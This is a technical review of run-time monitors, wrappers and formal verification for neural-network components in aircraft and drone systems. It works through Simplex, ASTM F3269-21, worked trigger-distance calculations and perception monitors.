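# Run-time monitors and wrappers for learned components: what they add to test and evaluation

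## What monitors and wrappers do, and what they promise to save

A run-time monitor is software or hardware that observes part of a system during operation and flags output that the system should not use. Engineers fit monitors to learned components, such as object detectors or controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A monitor is usually part of a wrapper, which is the software around a learned component that checks, limits, annotates or replaces its output. Engineers build wrappers because they cannot prove enough about the learned component itself. But the wrapper is software too, so they must also test it and how it interacts with the component.

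### Why testing the network is not enough

In one kind of camera-based landing system for aircraft, a neural network finds the corners of the runway in each image. Conventional software then compares the corners with the runway's known dimensions to work out the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation). *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system, which the Swiss company Daedalean built and flew on eighteen approaches in Florida with researchers from the US Federal Aviation Administration present. Guidance dropped out for a time on two approaches, and on the second flight it was slightly off because the runway database held wrong data.

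From several kilometres away, a runway may be less than ten pixels wide in a camera image, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the computed position by hundreds of metres (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, 2026). Most published work on camera landing uses proprietary images or a single simulator, according to the review in *LARD 2.0* (2026).

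Engineers normally test software against a written specification. A learned component has only its training examples to serve as a specification, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that these will always be incomplete, since nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Training fills the gaps with rules that nobody wrote down, and some of those rules are wrong in ways that a test set may not reveal. One classifier for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, so it would have scored well on test photographs with the same snowy backgrounds.

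The target for airliners is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, supporting that target with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, because a system that failed once per billion hours on average would still have a 5 per cent chance (e⁻³) of running that long without one. Three billion hours is more than 340,000 years of flight, and retraining the network would start the count again. However, the target applies to the aircraft rather than to the network alone, so a network error that other software catches in time does not count as a catastrophic failure.

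Safety engineers divide the work of showing all this into verification and validation. Verification shows that a component meets its specification, and validation shows that the system serves its intended purpose safely. Test and evaluation covers both by gathering and judging evidence that a system meets its requirements and suits its use. A learned component has only an incomplete specification to verify it against, so engineers fall back on testing, which would require the three billion hours mentioned earlier.

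### The parts, in the order of the data

In a wrapped landing system, input checks first test whether the network should handle the image at all. Every system has an operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. Daedalean's covers hard-surface runways in daylight and good visibility, so a night approach falls outside it. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the training data, and it can occur well inside the design domain. Balduzzi and colleagues found that they still needed images with desert backgrounds, so a desert airfield at noon might have been such an input.

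An image can pass both checks and the network can still get it wrong. An input is "out of model scope" if a particular learned component gets it wrong, whether or not the input is familiar. Valentin and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2026, use it for images in which the network fails to pick out enough of the runway's structure, and they look for this failure in the network's internal features.

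Output checks run after the learned component. Valentin, Katz and colleagues built one for the landing task in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), using a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty signal. Four runway corners give eight image coordinates, but a pose has only six unknowns, so the software can check whether the corners are consistent with each other. It finds the pose that best fits the network's corners, calculates where the corners should appear from that pose, and measures how far the network's corners lie from those points, scaling each gap by the error the network predicted. If the total is too large, no plausible pose explains the corners, and the software rejects the whole set.

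The team tested the check by taking the network's predictions on validation images and moving the far end of the runway by 184 metres. The check clearly separated the altered cases from the originals. This was a single artificial fault, and a fairly easy one to detect because it distorts the runway's shape. If the errors at all four corners shift together, the predicted corners can still fit a correctly shaped runway seen from a different position, in which case the check passes them.

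A monitor can also track the aircraft instead of the network, checking its height, its distance from a boundary, or its position on the runway. When any monitor detects a problem, the switch transfers control from the learned component to the recovery function, a trusted fallback such as braking or, in a landing, climbing away. This design, which moves control from an unverified function to a trusted one before harm can occur, is called run-time assurance.

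### From Simplex to ASTM F3269-21

The design predates its use with neural networks, and its inventors wanted a different saving. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted to help factories and armed forces that kept outdated computers because any upgrade might stop the plant. The usual protection was to run several computers and let them vote. Voting hinders upgrades because the other machines outvote an upgraded minority, while a single bug in an upgraded majority brings down the system.

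The Simplex architecture let new software run the plant while the plant stayed within a set of safe states, with a trusted safety controller ready to take over. One prototype balanced an inverted pendulum. Audience members could insert any bug into the control program while it ran, and their changes could improve the balance but not degrade it.

Sha later summed up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been verified. The fast program may rearrange the list but not add, delete or change items. A short check then tests whether the result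 is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the list. The output is therefore always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program. Sha's aviation example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller can stabilise. The second controller uses control laws from the 747 that have been in service for more than 25 years.

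Sorting is an easy case because checking the result takes much less work than producing it. Sha concedes that a control command may not allow such a check, and proposes testing instead whether the command would leave the aircraft within its stability margin. Perception is harder still because nobody knows how to define what it means for an image to contain a runway, so no short program can confirm that the network found the right one.

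Aviation now has a standard for the design: ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), known by its number, F3269-21, which replaced a first edition of 2017. It applies to any "complex function" that has not gone through accepted aviation design assurance, and a learned component is one example. Around the complex function the standard places four trusted parts:

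- an input manager, which checks incoming data for consistency before the other trusted parts use them;
- a safety monitor, which continuously evaluates the complex function, the aircraft or both;
- a switch, which passes on one source of commands at a time;
- one or more recovery functions.

### Handing over, altering, annotating

The standard describes wrappers that hand over control. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) shows one used on a taxiing aircraft. A network estimated from camera images how far the aircraft had strayed from the centre line, and the wrapper could keep the aircraft at normal speed, slow it or stop it. The team at Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, deliberately trained the network badly, such as on morning images only, and ran it in the afternoon. The wrapper intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The slides present a few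 such runs and no failure rates, so they do little more than demonstrate the mechanism.

Other wrappers leave the learned component in charge but alter an unsafe command before it reaches the controls, for example by limiting a steep bank to a permitted angle. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues briefly mention this option, as bounding an algorithm's outputs, in *ASTM F3269*, an account of the standard's revision by members of the group that worked on it. Such a wrapper may have no separate recovery function to test. But the aircraft follows commands that the learned component never issued, and the tests have to show that it is still safe after a long run of these corrections.

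A wrapper may also leave each prediction unchanged and attach a confidence value to it. The value is useful only if it is calibrated, which means that events given a 99 per cent probability happen 99 per cent of the time. In the landing system of Valentin and colleagues, the network itself predicts an error for each corner coordinate. These predicted errors were close to calibrated but slightly overconfident, and the team suggests enlarging each by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use. A confidence value can help prevent an accident only if a pilot, a filter or a monitor acts on it, and the team warns that the network may be highly confident and badly wrong on images unlike its training data.

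### The promised saving

Run-time assurance relies on a monitor being much simpler than the learned component it checks. A large network is hard to prove correct, but a monitor that compares a height with a limit may take a page of code, which engineers can verify thoroughly. ASTM builds its definitions on this difference. Designers set bounds that keep the aircraft safe, and any violation of those bounds counts as a failure of the run-time assurance system. The safety argument then depends on the wrapper detecting a problem in time and recovering, rather than on the learned component being right. ASTM promises that this lets designers use functions they could not certify by traditional means, including car parts with a long service history but no aviation paperwork, and upgrade them later with little change to the approval.

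A hypothetical example shows how large the saving could be. Coverage is the share of the learned component's hazardous situations that the monitor detects and the recovery function resolves. If the component creates such a situation once in a million flight hours and coverage is 99.9 per cent, an unresolved hazard arises once in a billion hours. The component then needs about three million hours of failure-free testing instead of three billion. However, supporting the coverage figure requires separate evidence from roughly 3,000 independent hazardous situations, typical of those the component creates, with no misses or failed recoveries. The calculation also assumes that the wrapper creates no hazards itself.

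Monitors and wrappers save verification effort only if the monitor and the fallback are simpler to verify than the component they guard, and Cofer raises this as a potential problem. A geofence is clearly simpler, because it compares a position with a line on a map. The taxiing demonstration is a less clear case. To guard one network, the team used three separate position monitors (satellite, camera and inertial), a fourth monitor for the network's confidence, a selector to choose among the position estimates and a manager to issue the speed commands. The team had proofs of correctness for the selector and the manager, but this is still a lot of added software.

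### What the design adds to the test programme

A monitor will miss some of what it should catch, so testers need to measure its miss rate. According to the National Academies report, engineers can test monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs only on novelties they have already thought of, and cannot check before deployment whether those resemble the ones to come. A monitor can also stop working completely. The safety assessment by Balduzzi and colleagues rates total loss of monitoring as "major" when a pilot is flying with the system's advice, and as "catastrophic" in its example of a fully autonomous landing. In the landing example, the monitoring function needs level A development assurance, the strictest level, as does the landing guidance it monitors.

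A false alarm is an alert or intervention that occurs while the learned component is behaving acceptably. The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard warned that false alarms undermine users' confidence and interfere with operations. Either the monitor or the learned component can cause them. For example, if the landing network underestimates its own errors, the geometric check raises so many alerts that the system may become unusable.

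Timing needs separate tests. The 2017 edition divided the delay into the time to process sensor data, the time for the monitor and switch to decide, the time for the recovery function to begin, and the time for the manoeuvre to take effect. The monitor has to trigger early enough for all four to finish before the aircraft reaches its limit. Triggering earlier adds margin but also interrupts more flights that would have stayed safe.

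The recovery function may perform less well than the learned component, but Nagarajan and colleagues stress that it must be safe wherever the learned component is allowed to operate. For example, climbing away is a sound response at 200 metres, but if the network is still guiding the aircraft just above the runway, designers need evidence that climbing away is safe from there too. Where either an adequate monitor or an adequate recovery function is missing, designers must add it or prohibit the learned component from operating there.

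Some designs return control to the learned component once the danger has passed. Engineers then have to show that the system does not chatter (switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers). They also have to justify the decision to return control. In the taxiing demonstration, that decision drew on the confidence monitor, which estimates whether the current images resemble the training data, so an error in the monitor's estimate could return control of the aircraft to a network that was still unfit to steer it.

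Finally, ASTM's promise of cheap upgrades is most believable where the monitor checks only the aircraft's behavior. A height limit stays the same whichever network is flying, although a new network may reach that limit more often or in new ways. The promise is less believable for the landing system's geometric check, which scales every discrepancy by the network's own predicted errors. Retraining that network may change the monitor's misses and false alarms even if the monitor's code stays the same, so the old test results no longer establish how it performs.

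## Verifying the switch and the recovery function

A wrapper that takes control lets engineers prove a whole system safe while knowing very little about the learned component inside it. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues (2024) at NASA's Langley Research Center described the Simplex design in a mathematical language and proved a general rule about it with PVS, a program that checks every step of a proof. If designers can prove the rule's three conditions for a particular vehicle, the vehicle stays safe whatever the learned component does.

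### The three conditions

In the rule, α is the learned component, β is the recovery function, and S is the safety property, for example that two aircraft stay more than 30 metres apart. M is the test that the monitor runs, and α may keep control while M is true. A real monitor works from samples, so it runs this test at least once every τ seconds instead of continuously, and m(α) means α running with these checks. G describes states from which β can still keep the vehicle safe. Γ is what the designers know about the starting state.

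- At the start the vehicle is safe, and either the monitor's test passes or recovery would work: Γ ⊢ S ∧ (M ∨ G).
- From a safe state, the learned component cannot make the vehicle unsafe before the next check, and if the test then fails, recovery will work: S ⊢ [m(α)](S ∧ (M ∨ G)).
- From any state in which recovery can work, the recovery function keeps the vehicle safe for as long as it runs: G ⊢ [β*]S.

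The sign ⊢ means that the right side follows from the left, ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Square brackets mean "after every possible run", and the star means that the recovery function may run any number of times. A run can end at any moment, so a property that holds after every run holds throughout.

G ties the monitor to the recovery function. Recovery has to work whenever the monitor's test fails, so the designers must make the test fail before the safety property is violated. If the test were identical to the safety property, it would fail only when the aircraft were 30 metres apart. The aircraft behind might still be closing fast at that point, and braking would come too late.

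The learned component appears in only one of the conditions, as a black box with limits on what it can do. In the team's example, a vehicle drives towards a wall, and its controller may choose any acceleration up to a fixed maximum. Engineers could retrain that controller without redoing the proof, which supports ASTM's promise of cheap upgrades. But something has to enforce the maximum. Engineers can measure a limit set by the motor's power, but if software enforces the limit by clipping the controller's commands, that software is one more trusted program to verify.

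### Two drones in a line

A companion paper, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (2024), applies the rule to three drone manoeuvres. In one, a drone follows another and must not get too close. An unverified controller flies the follower, and the recovery function slows it to its minimum permitted speed. Both drones stay between a known minimum and maximum speed.

Suppose the gap must stay above D = 30 m, the maximum speed is 10 m/s above the minimum, the follower can brake at 2 m/s², and the monitor checks the gap every 0.5 s. In the worst case the leader flies at the minimum speed and the follower at the maximum, so the gap closes at 10 m/s. It can shrink by 5 m before the next check. Braking then takes 5 s, during which the closing speed falls steadily from 10 m/s to zero and the gap shrinks by another 25 m. The monitor must therefore hand over when the gap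 is no more than

D + 10(0.5) + 10²/(2 × 2) = 30 + 5 + 25 = 60 m.

All three conditions hold with this trigger. The drones start more than 60 m apart. If a check finds a gap of more than 60 m, the gap is still more than 55 m at the next check, which leaves 25 m for braking. Braking uses no more than that, and once the follower has slowed to the minimum speed, it cannot gain on the leader.

Checking once a second would raise the trigger distance to 65 m, so a slower monitor has to interrupt the learned component sooner. Slagel and colleagues' draft of the conference paper has a different formula for this trigger, in which the distance shrinks as the time between checks grows. This is wrong, because a longer wait gives the follower more time to close in. PVS checks only the formulas in its own files, not those typed into a paper, so engineers should take thresholds from the proof files and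 test them against simple cases like this one.

The 60 m trigger is also cautious because it treats every follower as flying at full speed. A monitor that measured the follower's speed could switch later. If the follower were only 4 m/s above the minimum speed and could accelerate at no more than 2 m/s², it would close by 2.25 m before the next check and 6.25 m while braking, so a trigger of 38.5 m would be enough. This approach requires assuming a limit on the learned component's acceleration, and it relies on a speed measurement that might be wrong.

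In another example in the paper, two drones fly straight at each other, as might happen on a delivery route between tall buildings. The recovery function moves one of them sideways with acceleration A. Moving D metres sideways takes √(2D/A) seconds, and the drones approach each other at up to twice the maximum speed V, so the sideways move must begin while they are more than D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)) apart. For D = 30 m, A = 2 m/s² and V = 20 m/s, that distance is about 269 m with checks every half second (τ = 0.5 s) and 289 m with checks every second. The extra half second between checks adds 20 m, compared with 5 m for the drones in a line. The proof also depends on the oncoming drone holding its course, because it cannot swerve in the model.

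In the remaining example, an aircraft has to stay inside a circular airspace. The learned component flies it within an inner circle that has a warning band around it. When the aircraft enters the band, the recovery function turns it anticlockwise until it faces the centre, then flies it straight there. The proof that recovery works holds only if the airspace is large enough. The band must be wide enough for the distance flown between checks plus the diameter of the widest turn. The inner circle must be large enough that the turning circle can't enclose the centre, because the aircraft would then never face the centre during its turn. The recovery function calculates the length of each leg beforehand and the model leaves out wind, so a strong crosswind could push the aircraft off the path that the team proved safe.

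These cases have simple formulas because the motion is simple. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that designers have to devise a new switching rule for each system. For more complex motion, they can use reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a vehicle could reach within a given time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes Simplex designs that do this during operation, which works only if the onboard computer can finish the calculation in time.

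*A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) proposes doing most of the calculation in advance. Its tables list how far a drone could move over the next several seconds for each range of speed and acceleration. In flight, the monitor looks up the right entry, adds it to the drone's current position and checks the result against obstacles and boundaries. The tables deliberately overestimate the movement so that they include every possible path. The overestimate grows as the monitor looks further ahead, so earlier warnings are more likely to be false alarms. The paper leaves out aircraft that the system can neither control nor predict.

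### Handing control back

A system that returns control to the learned component must meet a further condition. The recovery function stays in charge while a test N is true, and control can return when N becomes false. Designers must prove ¬N ⊢ M, where ¬ means "not", to ensure that the monitor's test M passes whenever control returns to the learned component. In the head-on example, the learned component may take over again once the other drone is more than D metres behind.

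This condition keeps the vehicle safe but does not stop the controllers from chattering. The follower could regain control at 60.1 m, lose it at the next check, and repeat this for the rest of the flight without breaking any condition. Designers can prevent this by setting a longer return distance, such as 80 m. The follower then needs at least two seconds to get back to the trigger, and the proof still holds because any gap over 80 m is also over 60 m.

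Slagel and colleagues have a separate rule for showing that the learned component can regain control. It requires only that at least one run of the recovery function lead to a state in which the monitor's test passes. If the leader keeps flying at the minimum speed, the follower brakes to the same speed and the gap never grows again, so the follower is safe but the learned component never regains control. A run in which the leader speeds up would still satisfy the rule. Testers therefore have to measure how often and how quickly control returns.

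### Wrappers that alter commands

Wrappers that alter unsafe commands often rely on a control barrier function, a formula h(x) for how much safety margin is left when the vehicle is in state x. The vehicle is safe while h(x) ≥ 0. Under the definition in *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (2026), every safe state must have a permitted command u for which

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + κ(h(x)) ≥ 0.

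The first two terms add up to the margin's rate of change. L_f h(x) is the change without any command, and L_g h(x)u is the change the command causes. Both come from a model of the vehicle, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, which gives the rate of change of its state. The last term, κ(h(x)), is zero when the margin is zero and grows with it, so the vehicle may lose margin quickly when it has plenty but may not lose any when it has none. At each step the wrapper looks for the command closest to the learned component's choice that satisfies the inequality.

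For the two drones, with the leader holding its minimum speed and the gap closing at c metres per second, a suitable margin is h = gap − 30 − c²/4, where c²/4 is the distance that braking would use. If κ(h) is simply h, the inequality limits the follower's acceleration to 2h/c − 2. At a closing speed of 10 m/s and a gap of 75 m, the limit is 2 m/s², so a follower that cannot accelerate faster than that is unrestricted. At 60 m it must brake at 1 m/s² or more, and at 55 m it must brake fully. This intervention is gentler than the switch's, which would apply full braking at 60 m. But the inequality has to hold at every instant, so a wrapper that updates its commands twice a second needs some extra distance, as the switch did.

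The guarantee depends on choosing a valid h. For example, h = gap − 30 expresses the safety property exactly, but it is not valid. At a gap of 31 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, h is already falling at 10 m/s and no command can change that immediately, so the inequality has no solution. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (Panja and Platzer, 2026) reports that engineers often build controllers on unverified candidate functions. Numerical solvers can check a candidate, but rounding errors may lead them to accept an invalid one.

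Panja and Platzer provide exact proof rules instead. Their argument compares the margin h with a simpler quantity z. In the drone example, the inequality means h never falls at a rate greater than its own current value. If z starts at 5 and always falls at a rate equal to its value, it follows the curve 5e⁻ᵗ, which approaches zero but never reaches it. If h also starts at 5, it can never drop below z, so it stays positive. They turned such comparisons into rules in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine software with physical motion, and showed that control barrier functions are a special case. If the comparison is chosen suitably, a computer can settle the remaining arithmetic exactly.

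A shield does a similar job for a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes shields as enforcing safety rules written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time such as "the gap never falls below 30 metres". A preemptive shield removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses, and a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action after the controller has chosen it.

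Designers usually build a shield from a finite model of the vehicle and its surroundings. For the drones, they might divide the gap into 5 m bands and the speed into steps of 1 m/s, then list the bands that each action could lead to. A program works backwards from collision to find every state in which no action is safe, and the shield blocks any action that might lead to one of those states. The shield needs a complete list of transitions, just as a control barrier function needs accurate equations of motion. If a gust can carry the follower across two bands in one step but the model allows for only one, the shield may permit an action that causes a collision.

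### Verifying the monitor's code

A proof about the monitor's test is of little use if the code that runs the test is wrong. Goodloe argues in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* that run-time monitoring can protect a system only if engineers can trust the monitor. Several tools therefore generate the code from a short formal specification, which is easier to review than the code.

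NASA uses a tool called Copilot to create run-time monitors. An engineer writes the monitor as formulas over streams of data, and Copilot translates them into a C program. A specification for a thermostat, for example, takes the average of the last five temperature readings and triggers the heating when the average falls below 18°C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes CopilotVerifier, which checks each translation after Copilot makes it. CopilotVerifier proves that the specification and the C program start in matching states, and that if they match before a step and receive the same input, they also match after it. Therefore, both always raise the same alarms with the same values. In its default mode, the tool also proves that the C program cannot crash.

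While developing CopilotVerifier, the team found several bugs in Copilot, including unsafe uses of memory. In another bug, the specification gave the sign of zero as 0 but the C code gave it as 1, so a monitor that used the sign of a closing speed could have treated a steady gap as a shrinking one. The Copilot developers have fixed these bugs. NASA has flown drones at Langley with monitors that CopilotVerifier checked, and the monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal.

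Scott and colleagues describe the proof's limits. It relies on the Clang compiler to turn C into a form the verifier can analyse. The verifier runs Clang with optimisation off, so engineers who turn it on for the flight version have to trust that it changes nothing important. For decimal arithmetic, the default proof shows that both versions perform the same operations in the same order, but not that rounding leaves the answer accurate enough. The team also assumes that the code responding to an alarm does not corrupt the monitor's memory. In a wrapper, that code operates the switch, so engineers have to verify it separately.

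RTLola, another tool based on streams of data, calculates how much memory a monitor will need before it runs. This prevents the monitor from running out of memory in flight, but doesn't show whether the limits it checks are the right ones. In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues developed a new way of compiling RTLola specifications for air taxis, so that a certifier can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. They point out that most of the work of certifying a run-time assurance design goes into the monitor and the switching logic, but their paper covers only the monitor.

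R2U2 checks formulas in temporal logic while the vehicle operates. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, uses it with a camera-based taxiing network like the one in Cofer's demonstration. One formula raises an alarm if a large heading error lasts for more than ten seconds, so a brief error that the steering corrects causes no alarm. The formula defines the alarm exactly, but the team set limits of this kind using simulations. When they tested limits on the aircraft's distance from the centre line, almost no runs stayed within 30 feet, about half stayed within 40 and all stayed within 50. Proving that the code implements a 40-foot limit correctly would not show that 40 feet is a sensible limit.

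ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, takes a model that engineers have already proved safe and derives a monitor that checks whether the real vehicle is behaving as the model allows. While the measurements pass these checks, the safety proof also applies to the real vehicle. If the follower brakes at 1.5 m/s² when the model assumes 2, the monitor can detect the mismatch. By then the follower may already be too close for any recovery to work, so engineers still need to test the brakes beforehand.

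### Proofs written by language models

Proofs about moving vehicles used to require experts and a lot of time. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5, a language model from 2025, to propose proofs. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic and its extension to games, checked them. When a proof failed, the model summarised what had gone wrong and tried again. The model's mistakes don't harm the result, because KeYmaera X accepts only proofs that follow its rules.

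The team tried five hard problems, none of which the prover's existing automation could solve. GPT-5 proved all five, each for less than $24 in model fees. Without the summaries, it proved two. One problem, on cooling a nuclear power plant, had taken a human expert about three days. Another was about whether a train can stay safe when its air brakes take time to act, a question very close to what designers must prove about a recovery function.

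GPT-5 also helped to find safe control policies for four of the five problems. Each policy describes a range of safe choices, so engineers can use it as a monitor that checks whether a learned controller's command falls within that range. None of the five problems contained a learned component. The results therefore show that AI can write the kind of proof a wrapper needs, but they do not yet show that anyone has verified a complete wrapper this way.

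Related work is reducing the effort needed for other parts of verification. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), researchers used the coding tool Claude Code, with some human guidance, to write a correctness proof for one stage of a compiler. Proofs like this could eventually replace CopilotVerifier's assumption that Clang compiles correctly. *PROVE-RT* (2026) uses language models to write theorem-prover scripts for real-time systems, whose calculations must finish by a deadline.

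As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the statements that people ask the computer to prove. In *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, Doll and Shames (2026) present a library of control theory for Lean, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every proof. They warn that Lean does not check whether definitions are right, and that a slight change to one could make a false statement provable. For example, if "gap" were defined as the distance between the drones' centres instead of their edges, a valid proof that the gap is large enough could still allow the drones to be too close.

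### What tests must supply

The drone proof assumes the measured gap is exact. If the sensor can read up to 4 m too high, the trigger has to move from 60 m to 64 m, and engineers have to test the sensor to find that maximum error. This is harder when a learned component measures the gap, such as a network that estimates distance from a camera image, because its error has no obvious upper limit. The proof then applies only if the monitor has another measurement whose error engineers can bound.

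Aviation standards show how large these allowances can become. Many aircraft broadcast their positions, and a drone that uses those broadcasts to avoid traffic must check them against a second sensor. Torens and colleagues list six errors that the standard allows for: 185 m for the drone's own position, 185 m for the other aircraft's, 69 m for the second sensor, 77 m and 185 m for delays of 250 and 600 milliseconds at 600 knots, and 145 m for processing errors. The standard adds the squares of these errors and takes the square root, which gives a total of 367 m. This method makes sense if the errors are independent. If all six reached their limits in the same direction, they would add up to 846 m.

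The position figures are also 95 per cent limits, so larger errors will sometimes occur. A proof that the drone always stays safe needs a limit that the error never exceeds. A proof that used the 367 m would cover only the times when the errors stayed within it. Engineers would need tests to find out how often the errors exceed it, and whether a common cause, such as a faulty clock, could make several errors large at once.

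Engineers must also test the model of the vehicle. If the follower can brake at only 1.6 m/s² instead of 2, it needs 31.25 m instead of 25 m to stop its approach, and in the worst case the gap falls to 23.75 m. A worn brake, a heavy load or a tailwind could have this effect. Testers therefore need to measure braking in the worst conditions within the operational design domain rather than rely on an average from good weather.

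The model also has to describe nearby people and vehicles. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) proves that a robot can stop before a moving obstacle reaches it, provided the gap allows for the robot's braking distance, v²/2b, and the distance the obstacle could travel meanwhile, Vv/b, where v is the robot's speed, b its braking power and V the obstacle's top speed. A robot moving at 2 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 2 m to stop, and a person walking at 1.5 m/s could cover another 3 m in that time. A person running at 4 m/s could cover 8 m. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) adds that the safe distance also depends on delays in the sensors, processor and brakes, and that a more realistic model of how obstacles move would change it.

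Engineers also have to test their assumptions about timing. The 60 m trigger relies on a check every half second, and if a busy computer misses one, the follower can lose another 5 m. Scott and colleagues used randomised tests to show that their monitors' use of time and memory stayed within bounds. Such tests are good at finding typical delays, but the slowest case may need a combination of events that random inputs rarely produce. Testers should therefore load the computer deliberately, with every sensor and program running at once, and measure the time from when the gap reaches the trigger to when the brakes take full effect.

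Finally, the safety property itself may be wrong or incomplete. Engineers can look for missing properties by working through how each control action could cause harm. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) does this for a neural network controller inside a run-time assurance system, and its safety criteria include an exclusion zone for jet wash, the turbulent air behind an aircraft. The proof for the two drones requires only a gap of more than 30 m. A follower could keep that gap while flying in the leader's wash or losing height as it braked, and the monitor would detect no violation.

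## Measuring whether a perception monitor helps

The proofs for the two drones start from a measured gap. If a camera and a neural network measure that gap, a monitor has to judge during operation whether the network's answer is right, without knowing the right answer. Engineers have correct answers only for test images that people or simulators have labelled, so they evaluate the monitor on those.

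### Why perception is harder to monitor than control

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) starts with a factory robot that must not hit anyone. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a simple rule compares it with the robot's braking distance. Emergency braking in a car is harder because the car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow a little for a moving vehicle, and a laser cannot tell the two apart. A car that stopped for everything would hardly be usable. A camera image does show the difference, but nobody can write a rule about pixel values to detect it.

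*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) points out that conventional software usually cannot confirm the network's answer. Engineers therefore look for indirect signs that the answer may be wrong.

### Three kinds of monitor

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort perception monitors by whether they are meant to detect operation outside the design domain, unfamiliar input, or a mistake by the network.

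An operational design domain monitor checks the conditions of use against written rules. For a landing system, the rules might limit the aircraft's distance from the runway, its angle of approach, its bank angle and the weather. The monitor usually needs other sensors, such as satellite navigation for position and an inertial unit for attitude, because an image alone may not reveal these conditions. Engineers can verify the rules as they would conventional software.

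An out-of-distribution monitor compares each new image with the training images. A simple version calculates a few statistics, such as brightness and saturation, and rejects an image if any of them is extreme compared with the training set. This can catch fog or a failing sensor, but a lorry parked on the runway would barely change the average brightness. An autoencoder can also respond to content. This network learns to compress each training image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. It rebuilds familiar images well, so a large difference between an image and its reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar. However, the autoencoder is another learned component, and it can be bigger than the one it monitors. In the 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues, monitoring a traffic-sign classifier this way took 43 networks, one for each sign, which together filled 99 megabytes,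 compared with less than four for the classifier.

An out-of-model-scope monitor checks how the network processed the image. Dario and colleagues classify every monitor that reads a network's internal features or output as out-of-model-scope, including many that their inventors called out-of-distribution detectors. An odd pattern inside the network may come from an odd image or from the network misreading an ordinary one.

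One such method is box abstraction. For each image, the network produces a list of internal numbers. Designers run the training images through the network, sort similar lists into groups, and record the lowest and highest number at each position in the lists of each group. These limits define a box for each group. In operation, the monitor rejects an image if its list falls outside every box.

An ensemble runs several separately trained networks and rejects the image if they disagree. This takes several times the computing power of a single network, and it fails if all the networks make the same mistake. Rejecting any answer whose confidence score is below a threshold takes less computing power, but networks can be wrong with high confidence.

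Consistency checks test a component's output against facts about the world. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that flagged when a nearby pedestrian disappeared from a detector's output without having left the area being watched. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, which shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true false-alarm rate is no higher than 3.6 per cent, or about one scenario in 28.

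Valentin and colleagues' geometric check on runway corners is also a consistency check, applied within a single image. On their validation images, the size of the mismatch closely followed the distribution that theory predicts. Engineers can therefore calculate the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate, if the images in service resemble the validation images.

All three kinds of monitor can accept an image that arrives too late to be useful. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore recommends monitoring the flow of data and the network's response time as well.

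### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

The term "out of model scope" is older than its use in landing systems. It comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where f(x) is the network's answer for input x and Ω(x) is the true answer. A perfect monitor would reject every input outside this set and accept every input inside it.

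Whether an input is out of distribution depends on the training data, and the boundary is vague. When researchers brightened a set of photographs in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent to 80.4, then 55.2, then 37.9. It isn't clear at which step the photographs became out of distribution.

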